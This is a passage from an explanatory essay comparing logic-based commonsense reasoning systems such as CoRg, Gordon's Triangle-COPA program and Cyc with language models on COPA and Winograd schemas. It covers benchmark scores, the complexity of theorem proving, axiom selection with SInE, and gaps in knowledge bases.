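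OpenAI's model was *pretrained*, meaning it had learned from a very large amount of ordinary text before anyone tested it on COPA, whereas CoRg relied on its knowledge bases. The model answered 393 questions correctly (78.6%), about 130 more than CoRg's average.

### Winograd schemas, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 neither approach was good at resolving ambiguous pronouns. That year the IJCAI conference hosted the only competition ever held on Winograd schemas, offering $25,000 to a system that scored at least 90% in two rounds and came close to human performance. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, explains that good schemas are hard to write, so the first round used 60 pronoun problems, most of them from existing books and other texts. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". The system has to work out that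 "it" refers to the wart.

*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that the organisers tested their material on 21 people before the competition, and that these participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time. The organisers then chose the competition's problems from those on which people agreed most reliably.

Four teams entered six systems. In the original run, the best system got 29 of the 60 problems right, or 48.33%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused errors in the three entries by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, and on corrected files two of these got 35 right, or 58.33%. Later papers usually quote this corrected score as 58%. Sixty coin tosses give 35 or more heads about one time in eight. No entry qualified for the second round, so the competition never tested any system on an actual Winograd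 schema.

Liu's system was a neural network. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the other contestants used knowledge-based technology and had encoded only the knowledge needed for the published examples. On new examples they did no better than chance, as one would expect, since an axiom about trophies and suitcases doesn't help answer a question about a donkey's wart.

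Two years later, Trinh and Le got 70% on the same 60 problems by combining five language models. They also tested language models on the 273 sentences that had become the standard Winograd test. The best earlier result there was 52.8%, from a neural network supplemented with knowledge bases, and ten language models together reached 61.5%. Trinh and Le then ranked web documents by how many word sequences they shared with the test questions and kept the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents, most of them stories. A single model trained on these documents got 62.6%, and adding four such models to the ten raised the combined score to 63.7%.

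Choosing training text after seeing the test questions is a form of fitting to the test, although the selection did not use the answers. Trinh and Le point out that earlier systems had also collected their knowledge that way.

The larger jumps came in 2019. In May, Kocijan and others reached 72.5% with BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in words blanked out of a text, after further training it on pronoun problems. In November, Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with a related model, RoBERTa, after training it on WinoGrande, a collection of some 44,000 pronoun problems written by paid crowd workers. People score around 92% on Winograd schemas. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% without this extra training, though the schemas had been on the web for years by then.

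### The 70% for logic-based systems

Isaak (2022), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge: Are You Sure That We Are on the Right Track?*, reports scores of 93.1% for machine-learning approaches and 70% for commonsense reasoning approaches. He warns that such figures should be treated with caution because researchers did not all test on the same schemas. The 70% figure calls for more caution than his warning suggests.

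*Towards Addressing the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Sharma, Vo and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that searches the web for a sentence that settles the ambiguity. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak," it searches for sentences that contain "could not lift", "because" and "weak", and finds "She could not lift it because she is a weak girl." Two uses of "she" in one sentence normally refer to the same person, so here the person who fails to lift is the weak one. A parser turns both sentences into graphs of events and participants, and logical rules match one graph to the other to conclude that the man was weak.

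This works when a single link between two events, or between an event and a trait, decides the answer. Sharma and colleagues found 71 sentences of this kind among the 282 in the collection and tested the system on them. It answered 53, 49 of them correctly, and gave no answer to the other 18. It was therefore right on 92% of the sentences it answered, 69% of those selected for it, and 17% of the whole collection. A program that compares the probabilities of two sentences always picks one, so for a fairer comparison with the language models above, we could toss a coin for each of the 229 sentences that the system wasn't tested on or didn't answer. Its expected score would then be about 58%.

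Sharma and colleagues tested their system on the 71 of 282 sentences that needed the kind of knowledge it was built to find, so its 70% score is very weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. They were open about this selection, but a table that gives only "70%" leaves it out. Kocijan and colleagues mention a later test of the same system on a different selection of sentences, where it performed at chance. They credit Emami and colleagues (2018) with the first better-than-chance result on all 273 sentences, 57.1%, from a rule-based program that also searched the web for evidence.

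Sharma (2019) later attempted nearly the whole collection and, in *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reports solving 240 of 291 problems. For the sentence about the man and his son, the program receives a rule that if person1 fails to lift someone because person2 is weak, then the placeholders person1 and person2 refer to the same person.

The program matches the graph of this rule to the graph of the sentence. "He" matches person2 and "the man" matches person1, so "he" is the man. This is an inference anyone can follow. But the hard part of the schema is knowing that weakness stops the person lifting, not the person being lifted, and the rule already contains that knowledge. One of Sharma's three experiments did extract knowledge from text automatically. Kocijan and colleagues report a score of 84.2% for the program, which they attribute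 to people preparing both the sentences and the background knowledge. When a parser prepared the sentences, the same program solved fewer than half.

### Two triangles and a circle

Andrew Gordon, one of COPA's creators, got a better result from logic on a test with a much narrower subject. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a box with a hinged opening. Viewers described the shapes as characters with goals, feelings and relationships. Triangle-COPA consists of 100 questions based on this setting, each with two alternatives and written in both English and first-order logic. In *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (2016), Gordon reports that his program answered 91 correctly.

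In question 83, a circle runs up to a small triangle and pushes it, and a big triangle then chases the circle. The question is whether the big triangle is angry or wants to greet a friend. Gordon's program answers by *abduction*, which means looking for assumptions that would explain what happened. It works backwards through axioms such as this one, simplified here:

angryAt(x, y) ∧ etc(0.2) → chase(x, y)

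The axiom is a default rule with a number attached. It means that if x is angry at y, and everything else is right for a chase, then x chases y. The term *etc* stands for "everything else", and 0.2 is Gordon's estimate of how often those conditions hold when x is angry at y.

The best explanation that the program finds for question 83 is that the circle wanted to attack the small triangle, and that the big triangle likes the small one and was therefore angry. To score an explanation, the program multiplies the probabilities of everything it had to assume, treating them as independent:

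0.5 · 0.1 · 0.2 · 1.0 · 0.3 · 0.1 · 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.000054

The first four numbers are for the circle's goal, the attack, the liking and the order of events. The other four are for the *etc* terms that link these to the approach, the push, the chase and the anger. The product is tiny, but it only has to be larger than any rival explanation's product. Since the explanation includes the big triangle's anger, the program picks that answer. The program needed no training data. A reader can inspect every assumption and dispute every number.

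However, Gordon wrote 136 axioms about actions, feelings and relationships to supply the specific inferences that the correct answers required. Another 116 give each predicate a starting probability. He states that the program's success "owes much to the labor of hand-crafting the axioms". He also describes Triangle-COPA as a development set, meaning questions that a builder may study while building the program. The 91% is therefore more comparable to CoRg's 98.4% on its training questions than to its 52.51% on the test. Gordon's axioms would probably work better on new questions than CoRg's memorised answers did, since "people chase those they are angry at" applies to more than one story, but he didn't test this.

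Gordon could write the rules by hand because the domain is small. It has three characters, one building and a fixed list of predicates, so one person could think of most reasons why one shape might chase another. Gordon could also start from the logical version of each question, so his program never had to interpret English. COPA's questions cover shadows, earrings, broken toes and whatever else its writers thought of, so nobody can prepare for them in this way.

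Even in this small world, the program failed on nine questions. Seven of them involved how characters would feel about what had happened. In one, a circle and a small triangle are hugging when the big triangle pulls the small one away. An axiom saying that people are unhappy when someone separates them from their friends is easy to write. But the program reasons from events back to their causes, and the unhappiness didn't cause anything in the story, so the program didn't infer it. Two questions, one of them also among the seven, depended on a character's inaction, which the logical versions omitted. The remaining question was too large for the program to search in a reasonable time.

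### The record since 2024

Krause and Stolzenburg tested three language models on eleven sets of questions in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged 73.33%, Google's small model Gemma 70.91%, and Meta's Llama 3 89.70%. On COPA the three scored 63.33%, 83.33% and 93.33%.

GPT-3.5 chose an answer to 20 of 30 COPA questions and got 19 of them right. It declined to choose on the other ten. Told that a family had searched the neighbourhood, for instance, it replied that it couldn't tell whether their dog had run away or their jewellery had gone missing. Counting these refusals as failures gives it a score slightly below what word counting had achieved in 2011, which looks poor for a model of its size.

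Krause and Stolzenburg drew only 30 questions from each set, so one question moves a score by more than three percentage points. Llama 3 answered 28 of the 30 COPA questions correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79% to 98%. The averages over all 330 questions are more precise, but they mix sets with two alternatives, where guessing would average 50%, and sets with up to five. Llama 3's lowest score, 60%, was on a test with five alternatives, where guessing would average 20%. Krause and Stolzenburg also found that Llama 3 beat people on average, but they gave people only two questions from each set. All three models are now old.

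No logic-based system took part in this comparison. Gordon has moved towards combining the approaches. In *Automated Formalization of William Shakespeare's Venus and Adonis Using Large Language Models* (Gordon, 2025), he says that fewer researchers now write commonsense axioms by hand. He used a later version of Gemma to create the 673 predicates needed to represent Shakespeare's poem in logic, a job that a person used to do. The experiment produced no test score, so it adds no result for logic-based systems.

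### Unequal conditions

The language models had vastly more data than the systems they beat, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the method of reasoning. CoRg's network, for example, had 500 questions and some borrowed knowledge bases. But language models differ from logic-based systems in large part because they can use large amounts of text without anyone rewriting it as formulas, so giving both sides the same data would remove much of the difference being compared.

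Human effort is harder to compare. Gordon wrote his 252 axioms alone, while Sakaguchi and colleagues hired crowd workers to write tens of thousands of practice problems. Both efforts were aimed at one kind of test, but only Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the result on schemas outside their training collection. GPT-3 scored nearly as high, at 88.3%, without the practice problems, although OpenAI had put its own effort into building the model.

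The tests are also in English, which suits a system trained on English. Boguslavsky et al. (2020), in *Full fledged semantic analysis*, note that researchers as a rule apply logic-based reasoning to logical forms, usually ones that people have written by hand. On COPA or a Winograd schema, a program must first produce the logical form itself, and a single error in it can be enough to make the answer wrong. In a 2015 evaluation, Sharma and colleagues' parser correctly recovered 79% of the links between events and 89% of the links between events and their participants. If a sentence has one link of the first kind and three of the second, and errors are independent, the parser gets all four right with probability 0.79 · 0.89³, or about 56%.

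An English test measures parsing as well as common sense, so a logic-based system can fail it without reasoning badly. Sharma's 84.2% suggests how well such a system can do when people do the parsing and supply the knowledge. GPT-3 scored slightly higher on almost the same schemas, given only the English sentences.

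## Why do logic-based systems run out of time or facts?

In the shadow question, the derivation stopped at light because no axiom led from light to a shadow. Adding axioms can close gaps like this one, but each new axiom about light also gives the prover one more thing to try in every problem that mentions light. Builders of logic-based systems therefore have to choose between leaving gaps and enlarging the search, often so much that the prover runs out of time before it finds a derivation that exists.

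### How fast the search grows

Suppose that the prover can apply any of b facts at every step, and that the derivation it needs has d steps. The number of different chains of that length is

b · b · … · b (d times) = b^d

If 100 facts apply at each step, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible four-step chains. A program that checks a million chains a second gets through them in under two minutes. With ten steps, the same program would need about three million years. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion. Doubling the number of applicable facts from 100 to 200 also gives 16 times as many four-step chains.

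A good prover avoids trying every chain by skipping facts it has already derived, and it can also work from both ends. Taking two steps forward from the sun and two steps back from the shadow requires about 10,000 chains on each side, instead of 100 million in all. But working from both ends only halves the exponent, so each side of a ten-step derivation would still have ten billion chains.

A prover using a real knowledge base can have far more than 100 facts to choose from at a step. With the one-way rules that Schon and colleagues made from ConceptNet's links, a prover that starts from *sun* can use the word's 1,000 outgoing links. Their reversed rules, which closed the gap by leading from light to a shadow, would add the 637 incoming links, for a total of 1,637. If every word had as many links as *sun* (most have far fewer), adding the reversed rules would increase the number of four-step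 chains from 1 trillion to about 7 trillion.

Each either-or fact can also double the number of cases a program has to consider. If the program knows only that the dog is in the kitchen or the garden, it may have to consider both, and a similar fact about the cat makes four cases. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an example with equations in which 30 either-or facts lead to about a billion cases (2³⁰).

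### What the complexity results mean

A cleverer program may not solve this problem. Complexity theory studies how much computation a task needs, whichever program performs it, and its results for logical reasoning are mostly discouraging.

In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) define the program's task as deciding whether a given sentence must be true if everything in a knowledge base is true. Logicians call this relation between the knowledge base and the sentence *entailment*.

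In full first-order logic, entailment is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every such question correctly in a finite time. If the sentence does follow, a well-designed prover will find a derivation eventually. If it does not follow, the prover may search forever, and there is no general way to tell whether waiting longer would help. A very ordinary rule can start an endless search:

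∀x ( person(x) → ∃y ( mother(y, x) ∧ person(y) ) )

The rule means that every person has a mother who is also a person. Given one person, a prover can derive a mother, a grandmother and so on without end. Lenat and Marcus (2023) point out in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that if mothers are always older than their children, the rule must have an exception, or infinitely many people would already have been born. A programmer can build in a check for this loop, but no check catches every such loop.

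The task becomes decidable if we restrict it to propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers, only fixed statements, such as "the sun is up", joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, or about 10³⁰ for 100 statements. A program can in principle go through them all, looking for a counterexample, which is a combination that makes the knowledge base true and the conclusion false. Entailment in propositional logic is *coNP-complete*. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. A method that could would also solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

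Commonsense reasoning also needs default rules, which make the task harder. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) surveys complexity results for the propositional case. An *extension* is a set of conclusions that the rules jointly support. The rules about Nixon have two extensions, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. Twenty independent conflicts of this kind would produce 2²⁰ extensions, or about a million. A bold system accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one extension, and a cautious system only if it belongs to all of them.

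Both questions are one level harder than propositional entailment. A device that instantly answered any question about propositional entailment would make ordinary propositional reasoning trivial. Even with the device, default reasoning would, as far as anyone knows, still take exponential time in some cases, because a program would have to search through combinations of default rules and consult the device about each one.

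Abduction, the kind of reasoning Gordon's program used for the triangles, is at the same level of complexity. Thomas and Vollmer also list restricted cases that are easier. If every axiom has the form "if these things hold, then that holds", with no negation, a program can find some explanation quickly. But deciding whether a particular assumption belongs to any explanation without superfluous parts is NP-complete, and so probably intractable.

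These results are awkward for the theory of defaults because people seem to use defaults to save effort, dropping a difficult line of thought and assuming the usual case. Levesque and Brachman call it paradoxical that the best formal accounts make reasoning with defaults harder than reasoning without them.

### Trading expressiveness for speed

Levesque and Brachman concluded that any system that reasons automatically and correctly either uses a language that limits the knowledge it can hold or has no limit on the time it may need.

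An ordinary database is at the fast end. In one of their examples, a university's table lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. If we assume that the table is complete and that different names refer to different courses, a program can find the number of courses by counting rows. Now suppose we also know that csc148 or csc149, or both, are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only one with an odd number. Then csc149 can't be a computer science course, so csc148 must be, and there are three. A person can work this out easily, but it takes reasoning by cases, and the table has no way to record "csc148 or csc149, or both".

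They argue that the main use of first-order logic in knowledge bases is to leave details open. First-order logic can express that Bill has a male cousin without naming him, or that either Bill or George is Sue's parent. A map, by contrast, cannot show that a river runs through one of two distant towns without showing which one. Commonsense problems leave out many details. The shadow question omits where the speaker stood, how high the sun was, and whether there were clouds, so a language that required all these details would be useless for answering it.

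A program can quickly find a path between two words in a network like ConceptNet, but it may be unclear what the path proves. Levesque and Brachman imagine asking such a program how Clyde the elephant is related to Jimmy Carter. It finds that elephants like peanuts and that Carter's farm grew them. Both facts may be true, but hardly anything follows from them about how Clyde and Carter are related.

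Another option is to keep the expressive language and stop the prover after a fixed time. Levesque and Brachman call this a "pseudo-solution". It guarantees an answer, but if the answer is "unknown", we cannot tell whether the conclusion doesn't follow or the prover needed more time. What the system appears to know then depends on the speed of the computer.

Even if commonsense reasoning needs only approximate answers, these may not take less computation than exact ones. Suppose a knowledge base has two rules, "if it rains, the grass is wet" and "if the sprinkler is on, the grass is wet". Of the eight combinations of rain, sprinkler and wet grass, five obey both rules, and the grass is wet in four of those five. A program that treats the five as equally likely would therefore assign a degree of belief of 4/5 to the grass being wet.

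These are *Horn* rules, a simple type that lets a program do propositional deduction in time proportional to the size of the knowledge base. But Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the combinations is intractable even for Horn rules. For most of the restricted languages he studied, even estimating the count roughly is intractable. In such cases, computing a degree of belief is harder than finding a strict proof. Roth (1995), in *Learning in Order to Reason*, concluded that researchers should pay more attention to how a system acquires its knowledge, and began to study programs that learn to reason.

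### What worst-case results leave open

All these results concern the hardest cases. They show that every correct method will be very slow, or never finish, on some questions, which may be nothing like the ones in COPA. Deriving that the trophy doesn't fit because it is too big takes a few steps, and the undecidability of a logic doesn't prevent a program from finding them.

Levesque and Brachman accept this but think it helps little, because nobody has been able to describe an average question. A mathematician working on an open problem may be willing to let a prover run for months, but a robot that must check for rain before going out can't wait that long, and it can't predict which of its questions will be hard.

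The results are also not specific to logic. Levesque and Brachman point out that a system storing its knowledge in English would have the same problem, provided that English can express at least as much as first-order logic. The problem comes from requiring a correct answer to every question. A system that is allowed some mistakes, as people are, does not have to meet that requirement. CoRg, however, failed to derive the shadow because it lacked the necessary axioms, so complexity theory does not explain that failure and a faster search would not have prevented it.

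### Choosing a few axioms out of millions

A proof usually needs very few axioms, so much of the practical work has gone into guessing which ones. Hoder and Voronkov, in *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (2011), report that a set of test problems from Cyc came with more than 3 million axioms each, though every problem had a proof that used fewer than 20. A modern prover given only those axioms would find the proof almost instantly.

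The simplest way to choose is to take every axiom that shares a symbol with the question, then every axiom that shares a symbol with those, and so on. This tends to select nearly everything, because symbols such as "is a kind of" occur all over a knowledge base. Hoder's method, SInE (SUMO Inference Engine), therefore lets a symbol bring in an axiom only if it is among the rarest symbols in that axiom. If occ(s) is the number of axioms that contain the symbol s, then s triggers an axiom A that contains it when

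occ(s) ≤ t · occ(s′) for every symbol s′ in A

The number t is the *tolerance*. At t = 1, only the rarest symbol (or symbols, if several tie) can trigger the axiom. A larger t lets somewhat more common symbols trigger it too.

Hoder and Voronkov illustrate this with seven axioms, translated into English here. "Kind of" occurs in all seven, "liquid" and "beer" in three each, "beverage" in two, and each of the other words in one.

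| Axiom | Triggers at t = 1 | Triggers at t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| If X is a kind of Y and Y is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Z | kind of | kind of |
| Petrol is a kind of liquid | petrol | petrol |
| Stone is not a kind of liquid | stone | stone |
| Beverage is a kind of liquid | beverage | beverage, liquid |
| Beer is a kind of beverage | beverage | beverage, beer |
| Guinness is a kind of beer | guinness | guinness |
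| Pilsner is a kind of beer | pilsner | pilsner |

A person asked whether beer is a kind of liquid can see that it is, because beer is a beverage and beverages are liquids. But at t = 1, the words in the question trigger only the first axiom. "Beer" doesn't trigger the axiom that connects it to "beverage" because "beer" is the more common word, so the prover lacks a fact it needs to answer the question.

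If we delete the axiom about pilsner, "beer" occurs only twice, as often as "beverage", so it now triggers "beer is a kind of beverage". In a second round, "beverage" triggers "beverage is a kind of liquid", and the system can prove that beer is a liquid. Adding a true fact about pilsner can therefore prevent this proof.

Raising the tolerance to 1.5 fixes the original example, because "beer" and "liquid" can then trigger the axioms they share with "beverage". At a tolerance of 3, however, SInE selects all seven axioms. This is harmless with seven axioms, but in a knowledge base of millions, a high tolerance brings back the search that SInE was meant to avoid.

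The user can also limit the *depth*, the number of rounds. After the deletion of pilsner, a limit of one round would have left out the axiom about beverages and liquids. No setting is right for every question, and choosing the best one for a given question requires already knowing a good deal about its proof.

SInE won the division for large knowledge bases at the 2008 world championship for theorem provers, and several later competitors adopted it. CoRg used it too, but selecting more axioms did not raise CoRg's accuracy. SInE uses rarity as a clue to relevance, which helps only if the knowledge base contains the relevant axiom.

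Schon and colleagues planned to filter ConceptNet's links before selecting axioms. ConceptNet has about 40 types of relation, and some of them lead to websites or to words in other languages, which don't help with an English question about shadows. They also planned to keep only links to words similar in meaning to words in the problem. This would keep the link from the sun to light and drop the one from the sun to "star". But in a longer chain of links, the middle words may not be similar to any word in the question, so the filter could remove a necessary step.

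### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the most thorough attempt to overcome the dilemma through manual work. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, writes that he and Mary Shepherd started it in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". They thought a program could not learn from text until it had common sense, so people would have to write the first million axioms by hand. Lenat expected that the program could then begin to learn by reading from the mid-1990s.

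The axioms were things nobody bothers to write down. For example, people don't eat while asleep. You can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995, a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million axioms covering roughly 100,000 concepts. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, 2,000 person-years had produced tens of millions of assertions. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules and $200 million.

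On these figures, the team produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project. Some of that time went into programming, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of the takeoff Lenat had hoped for. People were still checking each axiom by hand in 2023. Hiring more people didn't solve the problem, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

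To find missing knowledge, Cyc's staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the head belongs to the horse, but if we replace "head" with "roof", the roof belongs to the barn. From this pair, the staff recorded that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The same example also led them to record that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse, and that the head is about a tenth the size of the body.

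They saved labour by making each fact as general as they could. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The second fact can't be made much more general, because different objects can share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

The best example of such saving is how Cyc works out that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. It could use a rule that nothing is both a moose and a mouse, but it would need on the order of 100 million such rules to cover the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Cyc's staff instead connected it to the Linnaean taxonomy, biologists' classification of living things, and added a single rule that two groups are assumed to have no members in common unless one belongs to the other. In the same way, Lenat replaced about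 a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons" with one general assertion about professions and a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors".

Lenat and Marcus say that generalisations like this reduced the work from a trillion person-hours to a few million. This worked because biologists had already sorted living things into a tree. No such tree exists for the causes of everyday things such as shadows, broken toes and a dog's disappointment, so no single rule covers them.

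### How Cyc reasons, and why its prover is off

Cyc's builders refused to restrict its language because they wanted it to represent sentences that ordinary first-order logic can't, such as one saying that a country wants another to worry about what a third will do. They therefore kept two versions of much of the knowledge, one in the expressive language and one in whatever form lets a specialised program use it quickly.

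To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to chain together many facts about what is located in what. One of Cyc's special-purpose reasoners works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. It applies the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem, and repeats this until the problem is solved or time runs out.

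When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its staff showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The staff often turned the experts' answer into another reasoner. People therefore had to supply shortcuts by hand as well as facts.

Cyc's general theorem prover remained as a last resort for queries the other reasoners could not solve. Lenat reports in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row reached it and timed out. After decades of this, his team quietly switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

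This is striking evidence that the explosion happens in practice as well as in theory. It's weaker evidence about provers in general, because this one received only the questions that every other reasoner had failed to answer. The knowledge base may have held no answer to many of those questions, in which case no prover could have answered them. Lenat is also our only source for the figures.

Lenat wrote in 1995 that his team had given up completeness in Cyc, meaning the ability to find everything its knowledge entails, to gain expressiveness and efficiency. If Cyc fails to reach a conclusion, the conclusion may still follow from its knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus therefore overstate the case when they claim that Cyc overcomes the trade-off between expressiveness and speed, because Levesque and Brachman's argument for that trade-off applies to complete systems.

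Cyc did not fully overcome either the lack of facts or the lack of time. Lenat and Marcus, who admire it, write that its knowledge is often not deep and broad enough and that its reasoning is often not fast enough. Liu concludes that it failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and that the company's secrecy made its abilities hard to judge.

### Facts that are missing or do not fit

Using several knowledge bases together can still leave gaps in basic commonsense knowledge. In *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning*, Tammet (2020) looked at six, including WordNet, ConceptNet and OpenCyc, the public part of Cyc. He found no basis for deriving that objects typically don't fly, that birds do, and that penguins and dead birds do not. The knowledge bases also lacked most basic facts about human relatives. They instead contained many details about particular people, places and events,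 and a "semi-random selection" of simple rules for classifying things.

Facts about how things are classified are easier to collect than facts about cause and effect, because dictionary writers and biologists have already recorded many of the first kind. But COPA's questions are about causes and results.

Even when the right fact exists, it may be in a form that the prover cannot use. The simplest translation of ConceptNet's link from *sun* to *light* is causes(sun, light). Here *sun* and *light* name two individual things, and nothing connects them to sk0, the particular sun in the shadow question. Schon and colleagues therefore preferred rules that begin with "for every sun". These apply to sk0, but they can be much too strong. ConceptNet's link between snoring and annoying your spouse would become a rule that every instance of snoring involves annoying a spouse, although single people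 snore too. The link records a loose association, and ConceptNet doesn't specify whether it holds always, usually or just sometimes, so the translator has to decide.

Parsing errors make the problem worse. If the parser wrongly interprets "cast" as throwing, SInE will select axioms about throwing, and the prover will derive valid conclusions from the wrong axioms.

Exceptions are another reason a knowledge base is never finished. McCarthy used the term *qualification problem* for the difficulty of listing everything that must hold for an action to succeed, and in 1980 he proposed circumscription, a non-monotonic logic, to deal with it. Even with such a logic, somebody still has to write down the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, teachers are typically sedentary, but gym teachers are not, except for one particular gym teacher, and further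 exceptions may apply while someone is recovering from an illness.

The program then needs to know which rule takes priority. *Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (Grosof, 1995) shows how to convert ranked rules into an equivalent set without ranks, so that simpler programs can handle them. A chain of n ranked rules becomes 2ⁿ − 1 rules, so three become seven and four become 15. This makes the conversion practical only for short chains or special cases.

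Adding facts can also make a knowledge base contradict itself. Tammet says the first-order version of OpenCyc is inconsistent, and he expects the same of any commonsense knowledge base with much structure. Several other knowledge bases avoid contradictions only because they leave out obvious facts such as "a cat is not a dog". Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could use one mistake about cats to derive that the grass caused the shadow.

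### Can ordinary provers be extended?

Tammet thinks these problems call for better use of existing provers and do not show that the logical approach is wrong. His proposal, GROK, keeps the standard search for first-order proofs. The prover collects as many derivations as it can within a time limit, and another program then assesses which are reliable.

GROK discards any derivation of a contradiction that does not involve the question, so a mistake about cats can't be used to prove something about grass. The program also searches for evidence against each answer and subtracts the strength of that evidence from the strength of the evidence for the answer.

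Each fact and rule has a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the program is 0.8 confident that Tweety is a bird, 0.9 that birds can fly, and 0.7 that things that can fly are fast. It multiplies these numbers:

0.8 · 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.504

If a separate derivation from the fact that Tweety is in the air gives 0.72 for the same conclusion, and the two are independent, the combined confidence is

0.504 + 0.72 − 0.504 · 0.72 ≈ 0.86

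Long derivations therefore count for less. Ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.9, give a conclusion with a confidence of only about 0.35. This seems sensible for everyday reasoning, where a long chain of steps that are each usually true is rarely convincing. Tammet admits that the method is partly ad hoc, and that nobody has a reliable way to measure how independent two pieces of evidence are.

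When default rules conflict, GROK applies the more specific one, so that a penguin doesn't fly even though birds do. Checking for exceptions at every step could start a new search each time, and some of those searches might never end. GROK therefore waits until it has an answer, then looks for exceptions among the facts it has already derived. With little time, it may conclude that a penguin flies, and with more time it may withdraw that conclusion. This is safer than an endless search, but Levesque and Brachman's objection to time limits still applies.

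The proposal deals well with contradictions and gives a workable treatment of exceptions. It does less about the explosion, because the confidence values rank derivations the prover has already found and do not reduce the number it has to search. Tammet was still building the system in 2020 and reported no test results, so the paper has no evidence of how well the extensions work on questions like COPA's.

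A better prover can't supply missing facts either. Tammet thinks that building a knowledge base that covers much of what a small child knows is still an unsolved problem. He also thinks it would be extremely hard to build one without a practical reasoning program to test it on, but such a program isn't much use without the knowledge base. Cyc's builders tried to solve this by writing the knowledge by hand, whereas Tammet expects machine learning to do most of that work.

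## Why does learning from text avoid those limits?

A language model also depends on machine learning, but it uses what it has learned without a knowledge base or a prover. It still answers quickly and seldom lacks a fact as basic as the one about light and shadows. Researchers give several reasons for this and often don't distinguish between them. Some reasons explain the breadth of a model's knowledge and others explain its speed, and some have stronger evidence than others.

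### No translation into formulas

A language model works directly on the sentence, so it avoids the parsing errors that can ruin a prover's answer. It also does not have to choose one WordNet sense of "cast", so slightly favouring the wrong sense does not necessarily make its answer wrong.

Yejin Choi, a prominent researcher on common sense in language models, argues that language is imprecise but expressive and robust enough to cover the vast number of commonsense facts. Logical formalisms, she writes in a passage quoted in *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (Richardson and Heck, 2023), "proved too brittle to scale beyond experimental toy problems". Sharma's program gives her some support, since it did far worse on Winograd problems when a parser prepared the sentences than when people did.

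Expressiveness doesn't make reasoning cheap, however. Dropping the translation removes a source of errors and leaves the search problem where it was.

### Facts that nobody has to enter

In their university course notes, *Lecture 18*, Juba and Li (2015) estimate that common sense consists of 10 to 100 million pieces of knowledge. Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected facts from the public, had 450,000 facts in 2002 and 1.1 million in 2014. Juba and Li remark that the job might take 100 years at this rate. At the average rate between those two years, reaching even the lower estimate would take about 160 years.

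Text supplies far more items of knowledge, and much sooner, but the number of items is a poor measure of coverage. Cyc eventually held tens of millions of assertions, within the estimated range, and still had gaps. KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims from text, had collected about 100 million, but Juba and Li suspect these include a lot of trivia and miss much of common sense.

Better evidence comes from attempts to add hand-built knowledge to language models. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* reports that this knowledge had contributed little to test scores compared with the models themselves. It helped mainly when there was hardly any training data, or when researchers knew in advance that it suited the test. This suggests that the models had already learned from text much of the hand-built knowledge that the tests required.

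### Degrees of plausibility

A language model gives every continuation a probability, so it can rank two alternatives even if neither follows from the premise. Contradictions also do much less damage. If some texts state that birds fly and others that penguins don't, training adjusts the probabilities to fit both.

Still, graded scores alone don't explain the accuracy of language models, since word counting also produced them and did much worse on COPA. They don't explain the speed either, since Roth showed that computing degrees of belief from rules can be hard. A language model avoids that calculation because it has learned to estimate the probabilities directly.

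### Using the whole context

When SInE selects axioms, it can leave out the one that matters, but a language model has no such step. Almost all current models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer combines information from all the earlier word pieces, with weights that depend on the words. In "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", the network can give "electrician" more weight than "telephone" when it processes "working", although "telephone" is closer.

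The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. OpenAI's pretrained model beat the 2011 word-counting system on COPA by about 13 percentage points, but it also learned from different text and had far more parameters. Winograd schemas provide stronger evidence, because a model that reliably gets both versions of a schema right must be using more than pairs of words, unless it has seen the answers.

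### Where the computation goes

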